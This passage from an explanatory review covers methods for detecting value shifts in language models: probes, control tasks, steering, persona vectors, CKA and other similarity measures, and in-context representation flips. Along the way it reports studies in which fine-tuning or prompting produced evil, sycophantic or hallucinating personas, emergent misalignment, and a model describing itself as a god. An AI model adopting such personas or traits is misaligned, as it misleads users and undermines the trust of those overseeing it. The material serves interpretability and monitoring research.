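AUROC is another name for the AUC described earlier, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Pairing each endorsing text with each rejecting one gives 16 pairs, and the endorsing text should score higher in each. The projection ranks 13 pairs correctly and ties on two, which count half each, so its AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. The probe ranks all 16 correctly and scores 1.

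The logistic regression probe uses *y*, even though *y* has the same average in both groups, because some subjects raise *x* and *y* together. Subtracting *y* therefore removes part of the variation in *x* that has nothing to do with autonomy. Marks and Tegmark describe this as a weakness of logistic regression for finding a feature's direction, because the probe tilts away from that direction to avoid interference from another feature.

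Raw scores depend on the length of the direction and on the constant *b*, so they are hard to compare. A simple calibration puts them on a common scale:

reading = (*s*(*h*) − mean score of rejecting texts) / (mean score of endorsing texts − mean score of rejecting texts)

A reading of 0 matches the average rejecting text, and a reading of 1 matches the average endorsing text. In the example, the projection reading is (*x* − 2)/3 and the probe reading is (3*x* − *y* − 3)/9. Suppose A's average activation on the test questions is (4, 3) after a control text and (4, 6) after the debate with B. The projection reading is 0.67 in both cases, but the probe reading falls from 0.67 to 0.33, a large move away from autonomy. The methods disagree because only the probe reading depends on *y*. The rise in *y* could come from a change of values or from a more formal style of writing.

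The scale has no natural midpoint, and readings can fall below 0 or above 1. A reading of 0.5 doesn't mean that A is neutral or that it has a 50% chance of endorsing autonomy. *Model vs. User* instead uses a probe to score all ten Schwartz values, expresses each score in standard deviations from the training average, and subtracts the security score from the self-direction score. The difference is closer to a measure of priorities, but it doesn't show which of the two values moved. The probe had an AUROC of 0.82–0.84 on annotated texts. The researchers note that they trained it on standalone texts but applied it to conversations, and that they did not check its readings against human judgements.

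### Control tasks

A high AUROC shows that the labels can be predicted from the activations, but not why. A probe uses whatever separates the labels, and a difference of means includes every average difference between the two groups of texts.

The simplest check is to compare a probe's accuracy with a baseline of always guessing the more common label. *GYROval* (2026) did this for an axis from obedient to emancipative values, which is close to the contrast between conformity and autonomy. On 60 items, a probe on Gemma-2-9B was right 96.7% of the time against a baseline of 90%, a gain of four items. A probe on Qwen3-8B was right only 68.3% of the time, but its baseline was 51.7%, so it gained ten items.

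Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a stricter check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech, which a probe could learn only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The neural network could therefore have done nearly as well on the real task by memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. The linear probe's higher selectivity (26.0 points, compared with 4.5 for the network) is one reason to prefer linear probes.

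A similar test for an autonomy probe could assign each subject a random label, so that, for example, all the helmet texts count as "endorsing" and all the uniform texts as "rejecting". High accuracy on these labels would show that the probe can recognise subjects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this kind of control for an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. On average, AUROC was 0.26 to 0.28 higher with the real labels than with labels shuffled within each position, so the probes were detecting more than position.

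*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the random labels in a control task don't guarantee that only the probe is learning. Its own method scored 74.5% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect a probe, but it doesn't prove that the probe is bad.

### Steering and ablation

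Control tasks can't show whether the model uses a direction, which takes an intervention on the activations. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

If *v* is a direction for autonomy, a positive *α* should make A favour individual choice more often on subjects that played no part in finding *v*, and a negative *α* less often. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along a direction *ŵ* of length 1:

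*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*ŵ*)*ŵ*

In *Refit the Probe*, removing a probe's direction reduced accuracy more than removing any of 200 control directions. But the information remained, because the model also represented it along other directions. So even if ablating a direction changes nothing, the model may still use the feature.

An ablation can also appear to work when it hasn't. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined errors in medical answers. Removing three directions out of 4,096 cut an error classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8%. But when the experimenters found the directions in one half of the data and tested them on the other, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Steering along the directions did not reliably change the model's answers either.

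Strong steering can damage the text a model produces. In *Model vs. User*, fixed steering towards security reduced Qwen3-14B's coherence score from about 80 out of 100 to 25 in conversations where the user also argued for security. The model fell into repetitive loops, so its output isn't evidence that it came to value security more.

Marks and Tegmark found that probes and differences of means classified statements about equally well, but differences of means had more influence on the model's output. This favours differences of means, the simpler method, although the evidence concerns truth rather than values. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that both reading a direction and steering with it is a stronger test than doing either alone.

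### What has been shown for values

If value directions reflect values and not quirks of the example texts, they should have some of the structure of Schwartz's circle. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this for 20 values, a finer division of the same circle. They computed a vector for each value from up to 200 pairs of answers, subtracted the average of all 20 vectors, and measured the cosine of the angle between every two of the results. If the values were evenly spaced around the circle, the cosine for values *k* steps apart would be cos(18° × *k*), which is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites.

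For differences of means, the rank correlation between predicted and measured similarities was 0.46 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper gives 0.37 in one analysis and 0.50 in another. Raw activations, without the contrast with neutral answers, reached only 0.22 in Qwen. The correlation held up when the researchers used new examples or paraphrased the old ones. It fell to 0.32 when they preferred texts annotated with a single value, so some of the apparent structure may come from texts that express several neighbouring values at once. The paper's very small p-values also overstate the certainty, because it calculates them as if the 190 similarities were independent, although all of them come from the same 20 vectors.

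The correlation was much lower, at 0.24, for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, which is the kind of model that would debate helmets with B.

The study also included vectors trained by gradient descent to change a model's answers, rather than computed by averaging activations. The similarities between these vectors had almost no relation to the circle (0.03 to 0.12 in Qwen). Yet they steered Qwen nearly as well as the other vectors, raising the share of answers in line with the chosen value by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for the difference of means. The gap was wider in Llama, at 6.0 to 7.5 points against 17.6. A vector can evidently change the intended answers without having the expected relations to other values. Steering towards one value with a difference of means also tended to raise neighbouring values and lower opposite ones, which the trained vectors did not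 do reliably. A direction for autonomy should show the expected relations to other values before anyone uses it to measure a value shift.

Jin and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B-chat, values from the same region of the circle had similar vectors, but so did security and self-direction, which should be opposites. This may be because all value vectors share a component for value-laden text, which Abootorabi and colleagues removed by subtracting the average. If so, without that correction, the reading for autonomy could rise when A merely processes arguments for security.

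ConVA uses the probe's direction to steer. It adds just enough of the unit vector *w*/‖*w*‖ to raise the probe's probability to a chosen threshold *P*:

*ε* = (log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) − *s*(*h*)) / ‖*w*‖

Three human judges found that the resulting answers put the target value first in 79–87% of cases, compared with 47–52% for a difference of means. This doesn't show which direction is better, because ConVA also adjusts the steering strength for each token, acts on many layers and turns off when a question is unrelated to the value. Jin and colleagues also checked which words each vector made more likely in Llama-3-8B. For self-direction, these included "independence" and "empowered", along with fragments of computer code. For security, they included "Installing", so the vector may still reflect the computing sense of "security" despite the careful pairing.

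A useful direction must also work on kinds of text other than the one it came from. BACH-V provides the best evidence that this is possible. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on abstract passages about ten values, including individualism and discipline, with GPT-4o scoring the relevance of every word from 0 to 6. They then applied the probes to stories about concrete events, such as one about children who spend hours deciphering a diary from the attic, which shows curiosity without using the word. In all six models tested, probes scored higher on texts about their own value than on texts about other values. The same was true of written reasoning about decisions. However, these probes measure how relevant a value is to a text, so the individualism probe can score high on a model's reasoning even when the model decides against individualism.

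Steering along the probe directions changed which events the models judged relevant to a value and which of two actions they chose, but not how they judged the abstract passages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors. They also consider a plainer explanation, that the models were already nearly certain about the abstract passages. The researchers had excluded events about which the models were nearly certain, so the comparison was uneven.

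### Persona vectors

The work closest to tracking a shift concerns character traits instead of values. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method for finding a direction for any trait from its name and a short description. The method generates prompts that bring out opposite behaviours, such as flattery and its absence, and collects the model's responses. The persona vector is the difference between the activations for responses that show the trait and those for responses that don't. Because it is computed from the model's own responses, it is closer to a measure of how the model behaves than a vector computed from texts about other people.

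The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Steering with each vector produced the corresponding behaviour. The researchers also wrote system prompts that encouraged or discouraged each trait to different degrees and measured how strongly each prompt activated the vector. This reading, taken before the model replied, predicted whether the reply would show the trait. A reading taken just before model A answers could therefore show the effect of a debate, but it could equally show a role effect, since a system prompt alone was enough to change the reading.

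The same vectors can track changes in the weights. For a vector *v*, the movement caused by fine-tuning is

movement = (mean *h*(new) − mean *h*(old))·*v* / ‖*v*‖

with both versions of the model processing the same prompts. Anthropic trained models on data designed to produce the three traits. Some of the data looked only loosely related to them. After training on wrong answers to maths problems, for instance, a model showed all three. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarises the underlying research as showing that persona vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning causes. In other words, movement along a vector goes together with stronger expression of the trait afterwards. This is the kind of relationship that a measure of value shift would need. But the training data was meant to produce large changes in conspicuous traits, and a correlation across such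 models says little about whether the method could detect a slight change in how one model weighs autonomy against conformity.

Interventions support the causal part of the claim. Subtracting a vector after fine-tuning reduced the unwanted trait but also made the model less capable. Adding the vector during training worked better. Fitting the data then required less change to the weights in that direction, so the model acquired less of the trait, with little or no loss on a general knowledge test.

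Persona vectors can also be applied to training data before training. The researchers scored samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with language models, by how much each was likely to increase a trait. Compared with models trained on random samples, those trained on the highest-scoring samples showed more of the trait, and those trained on the lowest-scoring samples usually showed less. This pattern remained after another language model removed the samples that openly displayed the trait. A researcher could score B's writing for autonomy in the same way to predict which parts would change how much A values autonomy.

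The method doesn't work for every trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure could not extract a direction for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model could be used instead. If A refuses to write anything that rejects autonomy, the procedure has no responses to contrast, and the missing vector is not evidence about A's values. When a vector can be extracted, it can remain useful through a lot of further training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early in pretraining could still steer the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. This makes it more plausible that a direction found before A meets B will still apply afterwards, although a vector that still steers a model may no longer give the same reading for the same behaviour.

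## Comparing whole representations instead of one direction

A probe or steering vector measures change only along the direction that a researcher chose in advance. If the example texts were poor, or if contact with model B changed model A in a way they didn't cover, the reading can stay the same while the activations change a lot. Measures of representation similarity avoid this problem by scoring how alike two sets of activations for the same texts are as a whole. They don't require labels or a definition of autonomy.

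However, most of these scores don't show what changed. A new writing style and a new priority can lower similarity by the same amount, and a move towards conformity can produce the same score as a move away from it.

### Four measures and what they ignore

Suppose a researcher puts *n* questions to two models, or to one model at two times. *X* is a table of activations from the first model or time, with a row for each question and a column for each component, and *Y* is the corresponding table for the second. Subtracting each column's average from that column gives the centred tables *X*c and *Y*c. For any table *M*, ‖*M*‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

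Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare neural networks:

CKA = ‖*Y*cᵀ*X*c‖² / (‖*X*cᵀ*X*c‖ ‖*Y*cᵀ*Y*c‖)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the two models treat the same questions as similar to each other. It changes when some directions are stretched more than others, but not when the activations are rotated, reflected, uniformly rescaled, or all shifted by the same vector. A measure should detect uneven stretching because, as Kornblith and colleagues showed, one that ignores every invertible linear change gives the same result for almost any activations with at least as many components as there are questions. This would usually be the case for language models, whose activations have thousands of components.

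Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It lists the dissimilarity between every pair of questions in each model and correlates the two lists:

RSA = *ρ*(*D*(*X*), *D*(*Y*))

Here *D* is the list of dissimilarities and *ρ* is the rank correlation. The way *D* measures dissimilarity determines which changes to the activations affect the RSA score, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. With straight-line distance, the score stays the same if the activations are rotated, scaled uniformly, or all shifted by the same vector. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses one minus the correlation between two activations. Klabunde and colleagues class this version as unaffected by a common shift, but that holds only if the shift adds the same number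 to every component. For example, the activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a correlation of −0.5, and adding (0, 0, 10) to both raises it to 0.98.

Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible:

distance = min ‖*XQ* − *Y*‖ = √(‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖∗)

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections *Q*, and ‖ ‖∗ is the sum of a table's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches space in different directions. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) centres each table and divides it by its norm, so that the squared distance lies between 0 and 2. After these steps, the distance is unaffected by the same changes as CKA, instead of only by rotations and reflections.

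The cosine between mean shifts compares two average movements:

cosine = *Δ*₁·*Δ*₂ / (‖*Δ*₁‖ ‖*Δ*₂‖)

*Δ*₁ could be A's average activation after contact with B minus its average before, and *Δ*₂ could be B's average minus A's average before contact. A positive cosine between them means A's average moved at least partly towards B's. The cosine doesn't reflect the size of either difference, or any change that leaves A's average the same, such as activations on two questions moving by equal amounts in opposite directions.

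### Why CKA can miss a value shift

The invented activations from the autonomy example show the problem. Suppose A's activations for four questions start at (7, 5), (3, 1), (6, 2) and (4, 4), the values for texts endorsing autonomy. Fine-tuning on B's writing then lowers the first component of each by 3, giving (4, 5), (0, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 4), the values for texts rejecting autonomy. The calibrated projection reading falls from 1 to 0.

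The average also falls by 3, from (5, 3) to (2, 3). Centring therefore produces the same four rows before and after: (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). All three products in the CKA formula equal the table with rows (10, 6) and (6, 10), whose squared entries add up to 272, so

CKA = 272 / (√272 × √272) = 1

The same happens for any number of questions and any added vector *v*, because (*h* + *v*) − (*μ* + *v*) = *h* − *μ*, where *μ* is the average activation.

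A rotation also leaves CKA at 1. Turning the original activations a quarter-turn clockwise gives (5, −7), (1, −3), (2, −6) and (4, −4). The entries of *Y*cᵀ*X*c are now 6, 10, −10 and −6, but their squares still add up to 272, because rotating the rows of a table doesn't change the sum of its squared entries. The old projection reading would drop from 1 to 0.33, even though the questions are still arranged the same way relative to each other.

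A CKA of 1 is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning and interprets a value of 1 as an unchanged representation. That reading is correct only if "representation" means the arrangement of the texts relative to each other.

Real fine-tuning can cause nearly uniform shifts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that fine-tuning left constant biases in activations on unrelated text. Adding these biases to a model's activations made it write text resembling the fine-tuning data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 32-billion-weight Qwen models on narrow data such as risky financial advice. They reconstructed the shifts on other prompts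 from the average shift on the training prompts and the 128 main directions in which those shifts varied. At the last token of the prompt, the reconstructed and actual shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. This part of the study had no harmless fine-tuning for comparison, so some of the shared shift may come from fine-tuning in general.

Leaving out the centring step only partly solves the problem. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) notes that the older, uncentred form of kernel alignment responds to a shift in the average. In the example, however, this alignment falls only to 0.96, even though A has moved from endorsing to rejecting. The uncentred Procrustes distance is 4.8, compared with 6 without rotation, because the best-fitting rotation absorbs part of the shift.

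A low CKA score could also come from one extreme item. If fine-tuning moved only the building-permits question, from (4, 4) to (104, 4), CKA would drop to 0.16.

The cosine between mean shifts does detect the uniform move. If B's average activation for the four questions is (1, 6), the gap from the original A to B is (−4, 3). A moved by (−3, 0), so the cosine is 12/15, or 0.8. However, this measure requires A and B to share a coordinate system. If B's coordinates were rotated a quarter-turn clockwise, B would behave exactly as before, but its average would be (6, −1) and the cosine would be −0.24.

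### Choosing a measure for each pair

| Comparison | Shared coordinates | Suitable measures | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before and after a conversation | Yes | Mean shift, cosine for each question | A text of the same length without B |
| A before and after fine-tuning | Mostly | Mean shift, with CKA or Procrustes distance | A copy trained on other writing |
| A and B from the same base | Mostly | Cosine between mean shifts | A third model from that base |
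| A and B from different bases | No | Corrected CKA, RSA, centred Procrustes distance | Unrelated models |

The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so each component of the activation vector means the same thing before and after. This makes the mean shift in activations the natural measure. CKA adds information about whether the activations for different questions have also moved relative to each other. CKA alone would be a poor choice because it ignores a shift common to all the activations, and the same transcript precedes every question and may well shift them all in a similar way.

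After fine-tuning, coordinates mostly stay in place but directions can turn, as they did in Tsatsos's models. The cosine between each question's activations before and after fine-tuning can help identify such a turn. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) computes this cosine between two stages of one model's training and treats it as a complement to CKA. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses both measures, after centring the activations, and explains that a pure rotation would keep CKA near 1 however far the cosines fell. High CKA with low cosines would be a reason to realign the activations before reusing an old probe.

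The noise study also compares two fine-tuned models with each other, one trained on clean data and one on a corrupted version of the same data. The same design could be used to compare A, after it interacts with B, with the copy of A that serves as a control for B's writing.

If A and B share a base model, researchers can test whether A moved towards B in particular. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) makes a related comparison by computing the cosine between the directions for harmful behaviour in every pair of fine-tuned models. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so even a cosine of 0.2 would be far from chance. But it would not show a shift specific to B if A had moved just as much towards a third model from the same base.

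With different bases, the remaining option without a translation between the models is to check whether A's similarity to B rises after contact:

change = CKA(A after, B) − CKA(A before, B)

This is the weakest of the four comparisons because a uniform move by A towards B leaves both terms the same, and similarity between unrelated models is often already high.

### How reliable the scores are

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed CKA for two unrelated sets of random numbers and got a score of 0.976 with 200 samples and 8,192 components. For data of this kind, the score is roughly *d*/(*d* + *n*), where *d* is the number of components and *n* is the number of samples, so 200 questions and 4,096 components would give about 0.95. A standard correction, known as debiased CKA, reduced the score in the experiment from 0.976 to 0.001.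 Any study with a few hundred questions should use it.

Even after the correction, models can have similar representations without any contact between them. Tang and colleagues compared seven models from different families, such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on 200 questions, and every pair had a debiased CKA between 0.61 and 0.80. With randomly reset weights, most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54, so training had made the models more alike although none descended from another. In a related test, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was slightly more similar to a separately trained Qwen2.5 model (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

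Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle which activation belongs to which item, recompute the score many times and find the threshold *τ* that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(score − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

or 0 if the score is below *τ*. A raw CKA of 0.97 with a threshold of 0.95 becomes 0.4. Researchers who report the best match among all pairs of layers must repeat that search for every shuffle, since two 32-layer models offer 1,024 chances to find a high score.

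The correction changed the evidence for a prominent earlier finding, that the representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models improve. In Gröger and colleagues' data, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by whether the models give each item the same nearest neighbours. If A and B come from different base models, shared neighbours may therefore be a safer measure than CKA.

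When comparing A with its earlier self, the variation between repeated training runs is a better baseline than shuffling. Shuffling tests whether two sets of activations are related at all, and these clearly are. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) trained 25 small models, five on each of five bodies of text, and measured reproducibility by using CKA to compare runs on the same text. A researcher could similarly fine-tune several copies of A on B's writing and several on control writing, then check whether the two groups differ from each other more than copies within each group do.

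A few components can also dominate the scores. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in some models one or two directions account for 50–90% of the variation in middle-layer activations, while in others it takes hundreds. *LastOPD* (2026) found that the largest component in each of five models was 32 to 83 times the size of the median one, and that two related models shared 93% of their largest components. CKA may therefore mostly reflect whether those few components agree, and miss a smaller change in how A weighs autonomy. *LastOPD* recomputes CKA without the largest 1% of components, and *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five that vary most. These components might also contain some of the change, so it makes sense to report the score with and without them.

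Averaging over tokens creates another problem. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that averaged activations had a cosine similarity of about 1 for almost any two words, because a single token near the beginning dominated the average. The study therefore excluded the first token.

Text length can also affect similarity scores, especially when one context contains a 20-turn debate. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) compared programs in different languages and found that the cosine between averaged activations correlated at 0.85 with the ratio of the programs' lengths. Using CKA instead changed the correlation to −0.35 and reversed the conclusion about whether Python resembled the other languages. The paper reports different results for CKA and the RV coefficient, which Kornblith and colleagues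 describe as equivalent, so the exact figures may depend on preprocessing. Reading A's activations at the same token of each test question, after transcripts of equal length, avoids most of this problem.

### Value-laden and neutral questions

A similarity score applies only to the texts used to compute it. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) found that models fine-tuned for different languages often had a CKA above 0.95 in a late layer on the source side of the translation task, but sometimes below 0.20 on the target side. Likewise, a comparison based on general questions could miss a change that affects only questions about rules and freedom.

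Restricting the test to value-laden questions makes the score more relevant, and neutral questions show how much would have changed anyway. *Value Entanglement* (2026) used both kinds of set, though to check value directions rather than to track change. Its moral set contains 464 scenarios with human ratings, and its neutral set covers the sizes of animals, the temperatures of US states and the wetness of weather. For A, the neutral questions should also match the value-laden ones in length, format and number, since all three can affect the scores.

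With mean shifts, the comparison is a subtraction:

specific shift = *Δ*(value-laden) − *Δ*(neutral)

This removes movement common to both sets, such as a new tone. The result is still a direction, so a researcher can compare it with a value direction or with the gap between A and B.

CKA can miss a value shift when it is calculated separately for value-laden and neutral questions. Suppose the activations for the four value-laden questions from the example move by (−3, 0), while those for four neutral questions with the same starting activations stay where they are. CKA is 1 for each set, so comparing the two scores would not reveal the shift. CKA over all eight questions together falls to 0.71 because the two groups have moved apart. Studies that use CKA to look for value shift should therefore report the combined score as well as the separate ones.

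Subtracting the neutral baseline can also remove part of a real value shift. Zhang and colleagues found similar movement on prompts far from the training data, and a stronger preference for rules might affect how A processes even a question about the weather. So a specific shift near zero doesn't rule out a change of values, particularly if A's representations moved a long way on both sets of prompts and those of a copy trained on other writing did not.

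## Changes during a conversation, when the weights stay fixed

Model A's weights don't change while it debates model B, but the direction a probe measures can come to represent something different as the context grows. Lampinen and colleagues showed this for directions that separate true answers from false ones, and their experiments are the most detailed evidence of how a conversation changes a model's representations.

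### Scoring both answers to a question

The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 27B and began with yes/no questions. A language model wrote the questions and rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct, which stops a probe from scoring well just by detecting the word "yes". The researchers removed ambiguous questions by hand. Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences).

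The researchers gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. This showed how Gemma represented both answers, including the one it would not have given. They then fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

A margin score summarises the probe's output at each point in a conversation:

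margin = Σ [*φ*(*q*, *a*⁺) − *φ*(*q*, *a*⁻)]

Here *φ* is the probe's score, *a*⁺ is the correct answer to question *q*, *a*⁻ is the incorrect answer, and Σ adds up the differences for all the questions. If the probe gives the correct answer to one question a score of 2 and the incorrect answer −1, that question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1.5 and 0.5, the question contributes −2. A negative total means the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones, on average.

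As with paired texts, the subtraction removes whatever affects both answers equally. This helped in one conversation where both scores fell somewhat. A study of values could do the same by giving A each policy question with two answers, one favouring individual choice and the other favouring the rule.

### Opposite day

The first test used a three-turn prompt in which a user tells the model it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two examples with false answers. The probe separated true from false answers cleanly when the context was empty. The separation weakened after the instruction and reversed after the examples, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. A direction for ethics, fitted the same way on questions about right and wrong, also reversed.

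Of these experiments, the ethics one comes closest to testing a value, but it doesn't show that Gemma came to approve of wrongdoing, since the model was following the rules of a game. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that both directions may have tracked which answer the situation called for. In ordinary contexts that is nearly always the true or ethical answer, because developers train models to give it. A direction for autonomy could also track the expected answer if all the examples used to find it came from ordinary contexts.

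To find a more robust direction, the researchers refitted the regression with opposite-day versions of the training questions added, still labelled by their real answers. The new direction had to separate true from false whether or not the game inverted the model's answers. The researchers used this direction in the main conversation experiments.

### Which representations flipped

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations to Gemma. In one, previously published, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same in both, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative, even though the probe used the more robust direction.

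Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives their accuracy, where a dash means that the paper reports no figure:

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
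| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Someone who only questioned the model would therefore have noticed the flips too. The change also spread a little beyond the topic. After the chakras conversation, in which the model had called itself a god, accuracy on questions about its identity fell to 63.3%.

The method may explain some of the stability of generic facts. The researchers chose a layer partly by how well the probe classified generic questions in these same conversations, which favours layers where the classification of those questions changes little. But the contrast between generic and topic questions also appeared at the other layers where the probe worked.

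The flips were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little reliable change, possibly because it processes long contexts less well. Whatever the reason, an experiment on a small model could underestimate what happens in a large one. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with an empty context, so there was no reliable baseline for testing a flip.

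Stories changed the representations much less than conversations did. The representations hardly changed when the context contained a user's request for science fiction and the model's story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's own name had more effect, though still far less than the conversation about consciousness. Geng and colleagues found a similar difference in behaviour. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated positions after reading long texts on political topics, a far lower rate than after debates, although the debates covered different questions. If A debates B in one condition and reads an essay in the control condition, the difference between the two conditions therefore includes the effect of taking part in any debate at all.

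Lampinen and colleagues also tested steering. They used a different direction, which is read just before the model answers and predicts whether it will say "yes". Adding this direction pushed Gemma towards "yes" on the chakras questions when the context was empty, but towards "no" after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar in both contexts. Testing a steering vector before the debate therefore doesn't establish what it will do at turn 20. The experiment provides less evidence about the factuality direction, whose causal role remains untested.

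### Replayed scripts and changing sides

Gemma had not written either of the replayed conversations, but its representations flipped in much the same way when it took part in a live version of the one about consciousness. Researchers studying A and B can therefore use a recorded debate in place of a live one, and can replace B's lines while leaving the rest unchanged.

Replaying scripts also makes the cause of a change harder to identify. The scripts included both sides of the debate, and in its own lines Gemma had already adopted the new position. Its representations may have changed mainly because of what it had apparently said, and only slightly because of its partner's arguments. One way to check would be to replay the debate with the partner's lines unchanged and Gemma's lines rewritten so that it never concedes.

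In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, Gemma's representation of the disputed claims swung back and forth as it switched between the two parts, so a reading from a single turn would have depended mostly on which part it was playing.

A sudden change of role late in a conversation had a similar effect. The researchers added one exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for the chakras questions moved a long way back, though not above zero. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell while accuracy on them stayed high at 94.8%, so a probe's reading can evidently move without a matching change in the answers.

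Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-play, in which the model's representations change to suit the part the conversation gives it, without a change in what it knows or believes. The swings during the argument are the best evidence for this reading, since a changed belief should not reverse whenever the speaker changes. The weak effect of stories also fits, because a story doesn't cast the model as someone who holds the disputed view.

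### Whether a changed role is a changed disposition

The philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?* interprets the same results differently. It treats the factuality direction as relative to a persona, meaning a stable set of dispositions that a model can adopt again in other contexts. The model may have no underlying judgement that stays the same across personas. If so, a model that adopts a new persona really does have different dispositions while the persona lasts. But the paper regards some roles, such as an impersonation of Charles Darwin, as shallow profiles on top of a persona, and cites evidence that they leave truth representations largely intact.

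Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, provide the most relevant evidence because they measured preferences through choices. They gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, recorded which one it chose to complete, and calculated a score for how much it favoured each task. They trained a linear probe to predict these scores. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the scores at about 0.87.

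By default, the probe scored harmless tasks an average of 4.52 points above harmful ones. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points higher than harmless ones. A comparison probe, trained on another model's representations of the text, did not show this reversal, so the wording of the conversation probably doesn't fully explain it. Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma's choices between two tasks by adding the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. Varying the strength and sign of this intervention moved the share of choices for the first task from about 1% to about 99%. Under six prompted personas, the average swing was about 90 percentage points.

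Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a set of preferences common to all personas. This counts against dismissing a change as "only a role", because the role changed the same internal quantity that controlled the model's choices. They argue that the shared direction doesn't simply measure obedience to the persona prompt, since steering with it could also make the model choose tasks that went against that prompt. The shared direction doesn't capture everything, because it predicted the evil persona's preferences only weakly (a correlation of 0.24), and *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait differently under different personas.

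Both interpretations predict that A will defend rules at turn 20 and that a probe will detect it. The interpretations differ on what should happen once A has no reason to keep arguing its side. Suppose a new speaker tells A the debate is over and asks it to plan a public park's opening hours and regulations. If A was only arguing a side, its probe readings and choices should return to what they would be after a control debate. If its dispositions have changed, it should still lean towards rules, including in choices on subjects the debate never covered.

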